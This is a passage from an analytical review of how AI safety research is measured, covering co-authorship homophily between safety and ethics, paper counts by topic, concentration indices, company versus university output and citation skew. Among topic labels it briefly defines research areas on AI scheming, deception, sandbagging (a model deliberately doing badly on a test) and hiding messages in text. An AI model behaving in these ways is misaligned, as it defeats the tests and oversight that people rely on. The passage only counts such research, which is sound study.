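Roytburg and Miller (2025) applied all three measures in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 (four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or security). They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

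Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to sort papers into groups. Of these papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords, and 609 "mixed" papers had both. They labeled authors in the same way, based on each author's papers. They then built one network that links people who have written together and another that links papers that share an author. They left authors with a single paper out of the first network, which reduced it to 4,564 people.

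| Links counted | Homophily among authors | Chance level | Homophily among papers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.1% | 51% | 71.2% | 52% |
| Those involving safety | 73.5% | 38% | 46.5% | 25% |
| Those involving ethics | 68.2% | 29% | 61.6% | 43% |

Roytburg and Miller report that homophily was well above chance in both of their tests, but they don't give the chance levels. The chance levels in the table are estimates calculated from their homophily figures, assuming that each group keeps its total number of links. The 46.5% for safety papers is nearly twice the estimated chance level, though it sounds low on its own.

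Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because writing a paper together is direct evidence of collaboration and of real engagement with a colleague's work. They describe citations as noisy, as an imperfect sign that one researcher has taken up another's ideas, and as harder to analyse because they run in one direction. This is a good argument for using co-authorship to study who works with whom, but a weaker one for using it to study whether safety researchers read ethics research, because people read far more papers than they help to write. Roytburg and Miller accept this and describe their results as a measure of social and institutional separation.

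### The half of authors who are "mixed"

Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) have published on both safety and ethics, 27% only on safety, and 22% only on ethics. This is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's statement that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one or the other.

Under Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a purely safety author has written only papers with safety keywords, and a purely ethics author only papers with ethics keywords, so two such people can't have written a paper together. If the calculation had left out mixed authors, homophily would have been 100% by definition. But it was 83.1%, which means about one link in six crosses between the groups. In every set of results, the overall figure is also exactly what the separate safety and ethics figures would give if there were no third group. The most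 likely explanation is that Roytburg and Miller put each mixed author in the field of most of that person's papers, although they don't describe this step. If so, the 83.1% describes people who lean towards one field, many of whom have published on both.

The number of mixed authors isn't a reliable sign of integration, because it depends on how much people publish. About 9.5% of the papers are mixed. If each of a safety researcher's papers had that chance of being mixed, a researcher with five papers would have a 39% chance of being a mixed author, and one with ten would have a 63% chance, even if neither set out to work on ethics.

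Another problem is that the same papers create both the links and the labels. Suppose two people have three papers each, one of them written together, and every paper is equally likely to be on safety or ethics. If each person is labelled by the subject of most of their papers, their labels will match 62.5% of the time, because the shared paper counts towards both. Shuffling the authors' labels gives a chance level of only about 50%, so some of the gap between 83% and 51% comes from the method. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

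The keywords also affect the result. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase can make a paper count as mixed. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics keywords, so work on regulating catastrophic risks would be more likely to count as ethics. In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords had a false positive rate of 41% and the ethics keywords 56%. The language model removed irrelevant papers afterwards, but the groups still depend on the keywords. Random labelling errors would make the fields look more connected than they are, because some collaborators would be placed in different groups. Errors that affect whole teams could make the fields look less connected, for example if a laboratory habitually writes "trustworthy AI".

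Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of the collection because these papers haven't passed peer review, may duplicate conference papers, and are too numerous to search without following the links the study was meant to measure. This excludes many safety researchers who publish mainly on forums or company websites. If those researchers mostly work with one another, the real gap is wider than the measured one.

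Even with these problems, a gap of more than 30 percentage points is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. People who lean towards safety probably do write mostly with each other. But that is true of specialists in general, and Roytburg and Miller don't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from their figures whether this gap is unusually wide.

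### How much depends on a few people

For each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between them. They found that 88.1% of these chains run through the best-connected 5% of authors. (Their abstract attributes the connections to 5% of *papers*, but the results are for authors.) They conclude that the link between the fields is fragile, and that removing the leading authors breaks it down much faster than in their null models.

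Their own figures don't support this:

| Authors removed | Share of chains carried by the top 5% | With shuffled labels | With rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the chains. Any two groups picked at random from this network would rely on the same few authors almost as heavily, so the dependence is mostly a feature of how AI researchers collaborate. The share also falls no faster in the real network than in the two null models as authors are removed. Roytburg and Miller stress that the top 1% of authors carry 58% of the chains at first and none once 100 authors are gone. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, and the share drops to zero in both null models too.

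Another of their results is better evidence that a few people matter. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of links between the fields fell from about one in six to one in eleven. The chance level stayed near 50%. Well-connected authors seem to account for a disproportionate share of the links between the fields, partly because they publish more and so have more opportunities to work on both subjects.

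The path lengths suggest that the gap between the fields is modest. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Within seven links, 33.8% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, close to the average of 34.8% for pairs in the same field, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

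### Papers that never mention the other field

The latest version of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* looks for isolation in what papers discuss, covering 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. The 1,780 safety papers come from the peer-reviewed collection Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh built for their earlier review, plus work by 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. The full set includes preprints, unlike Roytburg and Miller's collection.

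A language model read each paper, in full where possible, and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and *integration* is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, which gives four categories:

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
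| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. The safety papers that do mention ethics usually do so only in passing. Ethics papers are more likely to be confrontational (1.48% compared with 0.34%), for example by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

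The study describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores behind the 95.4% figure can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on noisy training data, for example, has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. The model was also told not to count shared topics as engagement, so an ethics paper about learning from human feedback, or a safety paper about fairness, scores 1 for engagement unless it discusses the other field itself. Citing the other field in passing isn't enough either, so 21% of the ethics papers and 34% of the safety papers count as disengaged even though they refer to the other field.

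The scores are also open to some doubt. The researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, 172 that the model had put in the three rarer categories and 100 that it had classified as disengaged. At first, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Where they disagreed, the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the human scores were then no longer independent of the model's.

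Misclassification would affect the rare categories more than the main result. If two in every 100 papers that the model called disengaged were actually engaged, about 67 papers would be added to the 163 in the other three categories, but more than 93% of papers would still be disengaged. The conclusion that few papers in either field discuss the other at length is therefore safe, but comparisons between small categories, such as the 32 confrontational papers and the 59 bridging ones, are much less secure.

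The choice of conferences probably also widens the gap. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at machine learning and language processing conferences. *Bridging the Gap* took its ethics papers only from AIES and FAccT, so it left out the ethics researchers who publish alongside safety researchers and may be the most likely to cite them.

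### Texts that converge while authors stay apart

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* also compares the wording of safety and ethics papers, using embeddings of their titles and abstracts. The average similarity between the two sets has risen over the years, mostly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper.

The researchers mention a less interesting explanation: many authors now write with AI tools, which may make all scientific prose more alike. They could test this by checking whether safety papers have also grown more similar to papers in fields such as computer graphics. AI-assisted writing wouldn't easily explain why safety papers moved more than ethics papers. But the safety papers come from both databases and laboratory websites, and year-to-year changes in that mix could produce the same pattern.

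The convergence, if real, is consistent with the gap between authors. Suppose one team trains a chatbot to follow people's preferences, and another studies whose preferences chatbots follow. Both abstracts will mention language models, human feedback, preferences and values, so their embeddings will be similar. The teams may still share no authors, cite different papers and attend different conferences. When two fields start studying the same new technology, their vocabulary can converge within a year or two, but working relationships take much longer to change.

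The researchers conclude that the two fields meet most directly on which human values AI systems should follow. About 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning as a way to reduce risk, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers deals with robustness to attack, compared with 20% of disengaged papers. A single figure for homophily or similarity therefore doesn't show that fields can be close on one topic and far apart on another.

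### Isolation from mainstream machine learning

Safety researchers could ignore AI ethics entirely and still be at the centre of machine learning research. Many do seem to be at its centre, judging by where safety papers appear. Silva defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and finds that 97.1% of the 2,182 such papers were at mainstream machine learning and language processing conferences. The other 63 were at the three ethics conferences.

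These figures should also be compared with what chance would produce. Mainstream conferences published 97.5% of all the papers in Silva's collection, so safety papers are split between mainstream and ethics conferences in almost the same proportions as papers overall. They make up 3.7% of papers at the ethics conferences and 3.1% at the mainstream ones, which makes it hard to agree with Silva that safety research barely enters ethics venues. Ethics papers, however, are unevenly distributed, since about a third of them are at the ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of the collection. The collection has no conference devoted to safety and excludes workshops, journals and preprints, so it couldn't reveal a separate safety literature outside the main conferences.

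The direct test of isolation is to count citations in both directions between safety and the rest of machine learning, since papers can appear at the same conference without anyone reading them. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that does this, but the search was small and didn't extend to the wider web, so one may exist. There is currently very little evidence on the question, and the best available is indirect. For example, reward-learning papers on CSET's older map were in clusters with robotics.

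Two studies of larger fields show how such a test could work. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of citations within and between machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision from 2015 to 2024 with the number expected if authors chose papers to cite at random. Each field cites itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected and cites the other two less than expected. Even these central fields of AI research are partly isolated from one another, so it would not be remarkable to find that safety papers mostly cite other safety papers.

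However, self-citation is a poor way to compare fields of different sizes. A field with a third of all papers can cite itself at most three times as often as expected, because at that point all its citations are internal. A field with 2% of the papers could reach fifty times. AI safety would therefore look much more insular than computer vision even if authors in both fields had the same citation habits.

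Comparing the two directions avoids this problem. Suppose that safety papers make up 2% of AI papers and contain 100,000 citations to AI research, of which 70,000 are to work outside safety. The number expected by chance is 98,000, so the ratio is 0.71. Suppose also that the other AI papers contain 5 million citations to AI research, of which 20,000 are to safety papers. The number expected by chance is 100,000, so the ratio in that direction is only 0.2. Safety researchers would then be following mainstream work closely but getting little attention in return.

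*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) calculates ratios of this kind for five subfields between 2000 and 2024, and finds that citations often flow much more strongly one way than the other. The ratio from machine learning to other subfields never exceeds 0.3, whereas the ratios between language processing and web search research have stayed above 0.5 in both directions. If machine learning cites even its established neighbours little, a low ratio for safety would need to be compared with theirs before anyone called safety isolated.

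### Harmful silo or useful specialisation

Roytburg and Miller, who criticize the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, argue that each field gives governments an incomplete picture. In their view, international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics offers little on technical solutions or catastrophic risks. They want joint conference sessions, and benchmarks that require a model both to resist jailbreaking and to treat groups of people fairly.

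Silva's more fundamental criticism is that the boundary between safety and ethics determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and no safety paper names Black communities. This is partly a result of Silva's definitions, which assign most research on social bias in language models to ethics. To reduce this problem, Silva also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers in the collection that focus on race, regardless of field, and found that only three described racial harm in terms of safety.

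Silva's most persuasive evidence concerns safety measures that cause harm. Several papers have found that removing toxic language, filtering hate speech or training models to behave well can disadvantage speakers of African American English. Their authors framed and published this work as ethics research, so engineers who build such filters and read only safety papers could easily miss it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* adds a technical example, a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. It also describes the risk that separate fields may reinvent each other's methods.

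The same study favours more cooperation but also sets out much of the case for specialisation. Separate communities can pursue different lines of research without weakening them through forced compromise. Researchers who stay out of the dispute can concentrate on concrete technical goals and may protect their funding from political quarrels. Some disagreements are about values, and a healthy field might do better to preserve them than to settle them. Specialists in verification would also have less time for their own work if they had to master the literature on discrimination law.

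The two sides often talk about different problems. Specialisation does little harm when a problem can be solved within one field, as with much work on noisy data, but more when one field's solution creates the other's problem, as with hate speech filters and dialect bias. Homophily counts every missing collaboration equally, even those that would have achieved nothing, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart. A more informative test is to check how many papers proposing a particular safeguard cite the research on its side effects. If designers of hate speech filters routinely cite the work on dialect bias, knowledge is passing between the fields even without collaboration. Otherwise, the separation is doing harm that someone could fix.

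## Counts of papers by topic, and what they say about crowding

An algorithm forms the topics on a map, but researchers who count papers usually choose the topics first and then sort each paper into one. Keeping the same topics makes it easier to compare years, although the choice of topics still affects the results.

### 2,328 safety papers at three conferences

A 2026 project used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper went into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers research on the most advanced models and on misaligned systems, so it is close to the narrow sense of AI safety. It contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the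 total.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The team did the count before NeurIPS 2026 took place. The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS will probably raise the 2026 total much more than the percentage.

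The team revised the model's instructions until the results seemed fair, and published the model's explanation for each classification. But they don't report how often its classifications matched those of human readers. The best available check is Silva's separate classification of papers from ten conferences, including these three, which put safety at 0.5% of papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. The two counts agree well, although both relied on language models, which could make the same mistakes.

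The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics:

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) | 164 | 7.0% |
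| The other 11 topics | 267 | 11.5% |

The largest of the other topics are tests for dangerous capabilities (55 papers), monitoring (53), safety in systems of several AI agents (45), and scheming and deception (34). Agent foundations has 27 papers and policy has 26. The smallest are AI control (9), strategy and forecasting (8), model organisms (5), biological risk (3) and AI welfare (2). Model organisms are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it.

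Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring grew from almost nothing. Because the total grew so quickly, a falling share doesn't mean that researchers abandoned a topic. A topic that fell from half of the safety papers in 2022 to 5% in 2026 would still have grown from 24 papers to 50.

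The figure for adversarial robustness also depends heavily on the definition. A public list of preprints on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries by September 2025, and a program that continues the list had added 2,806 more a year later. Most of that research concerns narrower systems, such as image classifiers, and the project's model would probably have classed it under reliability if it had appeared at the three conferences.

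### How concentrated safety research is

A *concentration index* summarises how unevenly papers are spread across topics:

concentration index = the sum over all topics of (papers on the topic ÷ all papers)²

The index equals the chance that two papers picked at random are on the same topic, if the same paper can be picked twice. It is 1 when every paper is on one topic, and 1 ÷ 17, or 0.06, when 17 topics have equal numbers of papers. For the conference papers it is 0.164, about what six topics of equal size would give. Interpretability contributes 0.080 of this.

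Merging two topics always raises the index, and splitting one always lowers it:

| How the same 2,328 papers are sorted | Topics | Index | Largest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17 | 0.164 | Interpretability (657) |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming merged | 16 | 0.195 | Interpretability (657) |
| Those two merged with safeguards | 15 | 0.238 | Attacks and safeguards (783) |
| Interpretability split into three equal topics | 19 | 0.111 | Alignment training (457) |

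Any of three topics can therefore come out as the largest, depending on how the same papers are grouped. All these groupings are defensible. A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post introducing a database of safety papers, asked for adversarial robustness to be split into several kinds of jailbreak. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has separate entries for tests of deception, scheming, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and steganography (hiding messages in ordinary text). The conference count would probably put most of these under scheming and deception.

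The index is a poor guide to neglect because small topics hardly affect it. If there were 90 papers on AI control instead of 9, it would fall only from 0.164 to 0.154. It also doesn't depend on which topic is largest. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the events recorded in *A genealogy of AI safety* for 2005–2013 to 6% for 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The largest category would contribute 0.45 to the index in the first period and 0.36 in the second, a small difference for such a large change in the field.

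The published topic counts combine all years, but 91% of the papers are from 2024 to 2026, so the index of 0.164 mainly describes recent research. Toner and Acharya's eight clusters cover an earlier period, with papers up to 2021. Grouping the clusters into Toner and Acharya's three areas puts 40% of the papers in robustness, 33% in interpretability and 27% in reward learning, for an index of 0.34. The conference papers have an index of 0.33 when grouped similarly, with adversarial robustness and red-teaming in one group, alignment training and scalable oversight in another, and interpretability on its own.

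This comparison gives no sign that safety research has become more concentrated, but it is a weak test. The two counts define safety differently, and both periods are close to 0.33, the lowest value the index can take with three categories. The index also wouldn't detect specialisation within each area.

Comparing single years would be more informative, but small numbers inflate the index. Nine papers drawn at random from the 17 topics, in their overall proportions, would have an average index of 0.26, whereas 999 papers would average 0.165. So the field would seem to have become less concentrated since 2019 even if only its size had changed. Calculating the chance that two *different* papers share a topic removes this bias, but a figure based on nine papers would still be very uncertain.

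### Why estimates of safety's share differ

Estimates of safety's share of AI research range from under 1% to about 12%. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) gives the highest estimate, based on a keyword search of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

| Count | Sense of AI safety | Papers it is a share of | Years | Share |
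|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Narrow | All papers in AI clusters | Up to 2021 | Under 1% |
| Conference classification | Narrow | Three conferences | 2019–2021 | 0.6% |
| ETO | Broad | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Conference classification | Narrow | Three conferences | 2019–2023 | 0.9% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Broad | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL conferences | 2025 | About 12% |
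| Conference classification | Narrow | Two conferences | 2026 | 8.3% |

The main reason for the gap between ETO's 2% and the 8.3% for 2026 is the difference in years. From 2019 to 2023, safety made up only 0.9% of papers at the three conferences, less than half of ETO's figure for almost the same years, and most of the growth came later. For the years up to 2021, the conference figure of 0.6% is also consistent with Toner and Acharya's estimate, though they looked at a far wider range of publications.

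Different definitions of safety explain much of the remaining difference between the counts. Chalkidis and Søgaard include research on discrimination, hate speech, misinformation and factual errors, which are the largest areas in their results. They classify about 9% of papers as safety research in 2022 and 12% in 2025, compared with 1.0% and 6.1% in the narrow count. By the broad count, safety research grew only slightly faster than AI research overall, while its share grew sixfold by the narrow count.

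The third difference is in what counts as AI research. ETO's article counts by country, and each country's share of the world total, imply about 1.8 to 1.9 million English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024. The three conferences accepted 31,566 papers in those six years, or roughly one in 60. Much of the remainder applies AI to other subjects. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, about 10% of English-language AI research has a medical application. A hospital's study of scan-reading software adds to the AI total but would seldom be about safety or appear at a machine learning conference. The 8.3% therefore can't be applied to AI research as a whole, and none of these counts gives a figure for all of AI in 2026.

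ETO's 2% comes from about 45,000 articles that its program labelled as safety research. At the error rates from ETO's test, about 32,900 of those labels would be correct and the program would have missed another 8,300 safety articles, for a true total of about 41,200. But safety papers are much rarer in AI research as a whole than they were in the test, so false labels probably make up a larger share of the 45,000, and the true total could be much lower. ETO describes its figures as estimates.

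### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Social Science Research Council, compares the research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). The team used a language model to find 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 12.5% of the 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Their table gives totals of 6,104 papers for the universities and 2,157 for the companies, which together are 1,178 fewer than 9,439. If those totals already include the safety papers, the 9,439 figure counts them twice and the share is 14.3%.

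To avoid counting joint work twice, Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. On this basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. The universities gave far more attention to ethics and bias than the companies did.

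The team also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords connected with eight risks or settings that matter once a system is in use:

| Subject | University papers | Share of 3,578 | Company papers | Share of 1,527 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
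| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, but a much smaller share to medicine and misinformation. The shares are about the same for the last four subjects, so companies published few papers on these mainly because they publish few papers overall. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed systems, but by this measure universities neglect several of those risks just as much.

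The searches were also too narrow to support strong claims about neglect. The keywords for medicine covered hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so the search would miss a paper about patients that used none of those words. But many of the papers the searches did find weren't about safety. Only 26% of those on medicine and 18% of those on finance were in the safety and reliability group.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and concern about existential risk. Both explanations are plausible, but paper counts can't distinguish between them. A company might test its models before release because it fears a catastrophe, because customers expect a reliable product, or because test results are easier to publish than users' conversations.

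### What would show that a topic is crowded

Three kinds of evidence can help to show whether a topic is crowded: falling returns, repeated results, and better uses for the researchers' time.

*Falling returns* means that each new paper adds less than earlier ones did. Suppose that progress on a topic rises with the square root of the number of papers, so that four times as many papers bring twice as much progress. With 657 papers on interpretability and 9 on AI control, the next interpretability paper would add about 12% as much as the next control paper if the two topics were equally important. Interpretability would be the better choice only if it were more than about 8.5 times as important. If returns fell faster, with the gain from a new paper inversely proportional to the number already published, it would have to be more than 73 times as important.

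The paper counts are the same in both cases. To choose between the topics, a funder would need to know how quickly returns fall, how much each problem matters, and how to measure progress without counting papers. For attacks on language models, this measure might be how much effort an attacker needs to get past the best available defence. Interpretability has no equally obvious measure.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* covers nearly 4,000 papers and gives one person's opinion that most are not substantive, because academic careers reward novel papers that other academics cite. The post doesn't compare topics, and its author advises readers not to rely on the novelty scores Claude gave the papers. A better way to test whether large topics produce more repeated results would be to ask specialists to read a random sample of new papers from a large topic and a small one,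 without knowing who wrote them, and mark the findings that were already known. The specialists would also have to separate accidental duplicates from checks on earlier work, which are useful because a result from an older model may not hold for a newer one.

*Better uses for the same people* depend on what those people can and would do. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a recorded link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. The search missed some links, but most of the growth seems to have come from researchers outside the established safety community, many of whom might otherwise have worked on general machine learning. A topic that attracts such people can grow very large without taking anyone away from other safety problems. This could also have happened with adversarial examples.

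A position paper on AI security uses counts of papers to argue that researchers should shift effort within the topic, from attacks to defences. It classified 1,162 works cited in 16 reviews and found 1.24 papers on attacks for every paper on defences. In another 21 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15. The paper doesn't claim that the numbers should be equal, but it suggests that defences are lagging behind. The ratio alone can't establish this, because one good defence may be worth more than many attacks, and a defence is hard to trust until many people have tried to break it. The case would be stronger if published attacks kept exposing the same weaknesses while few researchers tried to fix them.

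### Evidence from large fields of science

*Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that a field's growth can slow its progress. Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. New papers were also less likely to become highly cited or to disrupt existing work. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many new papers fall back on familiar ones, which makes it harder for new ideas to get attention.

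For this to apply to a safety topic, the topic would have to be large enough to overwhelm its readers. The largest fields in Chu and Evans's study publish around 100,000 papers a year, while the three conferences accepted 657 interpretability papers in nearly eight years. Even with preprints and other venues included, an interpretability specialist can probably keep up with a much larger share of the topic than an electrical engineer can of electrical engineering. Machine learning as a whole is closer in size to those fields, and its size may hurt safety researchers whichever topic they choose.

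Citations would also have to reflect progress accurately. If interpretability researchers kept citing the same ten papers while their methods improved, the list of most-cited papers would not show the improvement. The finding also concerns attention more than the supply of good problems. Even if a topic had plenty left to discover, new discoveries might go unnoticed, and better reviews could then help more than moving researchers elsewhere.

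Researchers could test part of this with existing data by checking how much each safety topic's list of most-cited papers changes from year to year, and whether it changes less as the topic grows. They would need to treat very young topics separately, because those lists change quickly whatever the topic's size.

### Why a topic may be large or small

Importance and tractability both attract researchers, so a large topic may be where more work is useful. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five reasons why some AI risks receive more attention than others: the law requires companies to address them, addressing them makes products more attractive, the harm is easy to recognise, progress is quick, or academics are following the companies' lead. They acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Some of these reasons suggest misplaced effort, but others don't. For example, offensive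 text is easier to detect than a gradual loss of skill, and it makes sense to work on problems that can be fixed.

A topic can also grow because its method has succeeded, as when reinforcement learning from human feedback became standard practice. Counting every paper on it as safety research would make the topic look crowded, even though most of the authors may have had no interest in the safety problem.

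A topic may be small because it is new. A reader pointed out that IAPS's survey of company research contained no papers on AI control, but the survey ended in July 2024, only seven months after the paper that launched the subject. A topic may also be small because people tried it and made little progress, and paper counts don't distinguish those failures from problems nobody has attempted. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has a related limitation. Its authors try to include early work but say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people already know how to write papers about.

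Other topics have few papers in the venues that were counted but more elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten papers on threats to cognition and mental health among about 18,000 at the 2025 conferences, and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities through reliance on AI. They also describe considerable attention to these risks elsewhere in academia. This supports their claim that the machine learning community overlooks the subject, but a psychologist looking for a neglected topic might conclude that this one isn't neglected.

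Some work produces almost no papers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their database on moderating and filtering content, although AI companies use such systems widely. Company engineers may have spent years on the problem without publishing. If so, another engineer there might add little, but an outside researcher could add a great deal by publishing a careful test of the filters.

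## Whether citation counts measure effort or influence

AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023 had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles, according to ETO, which uses the broad sense of AI safety. If about 2% of AI articles are on safety and each has 1.75 times the average number of citations, safety has about 3.5% of the citations. The extra citations depend on what other authors did after the articles appeared, so they don't show that safety gets more work than its share of articles suggests.

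Average citations per article can fall while output grows. In the previous edition of these figures, covering 2017 to 2022, ETO reported an average of 33 citations for safety articles and 16 for AI articles. The AI average was the same in the next edition, but the safety average fell by 15% as the number of safety articles rose from about 30,000 to 45,000. Total citations to safety articles still rose, from roughly 990,000 to 1.26 million. The average most likely fell because an unusually large number of safety articles came out in 2023 and had had little time to gather citations.

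### A few articles hold most of the citations

An average describes a typical article poorly when a few articles have most of the citations. ETO gives figures by country for 2019–2024, both for all articles and for top-cited articles, which it defines as the 10% of articles in each year with the most citations. American organisations have more than their share of top-cited articles, since 14% of their safety articles qualify.

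| US articles, 2019–2024 | All articles | Average citations | Top-cited articles | Average citations | Top-cited articles' share of citations | Average for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 | 235.3 | 68% | 17.9 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 6,064 | 43.3 | 854 | 226.4 | 74% | 13.3 |
| All AI | 261,681 | 33.9 | 43,026 | 152.6 | 74% | 10.5 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. The second row comes from ETO's *Adversarial machine learning*, and the third from ETO's figures for AI as a whole.

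About one-seventh of American safety articles have two-thirds of the citations, and the rest average about 18 each. The top-cited articles surely didn't take two-thirds of the work. Citations are no more skewed in safety than elsewhere in AI, and the skew doesn't explain why safety articles have more citations. Outside the top-cited group, American safety articles still have 70% more citations than American AI articles do.

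Part of the explanation is where the authors work. American organisations contributed to 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles, and their articles on either subject have more citations than those from most countries. Indian organisations, whose articles have few citations, contributed to 4% of safety articles and 10% of AI articles. In the nine countries that appear in both of ETO's main tables, safety's citation lead over AI ranges from 11% in the United Kingdom to 94% in Japan. Only Japan's lead exceeds the 75% that ETO found worldwide, though the worldwide figures cover a slightly earlier period. A good part of the worldwide gap may therefore come from which countries work on safety rather than from the subject itself.

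Differences between organisations are larger still. The Technical University of Munich contributed to 340 safety articles, which averaged 27.5 citations, and Microsoft contributed to 326, which averaged 99.7. Microsoft may have put more effort into each article, but these figures are no evidence that it put in 3.6 times as much.

### What the most-cited works are cited for

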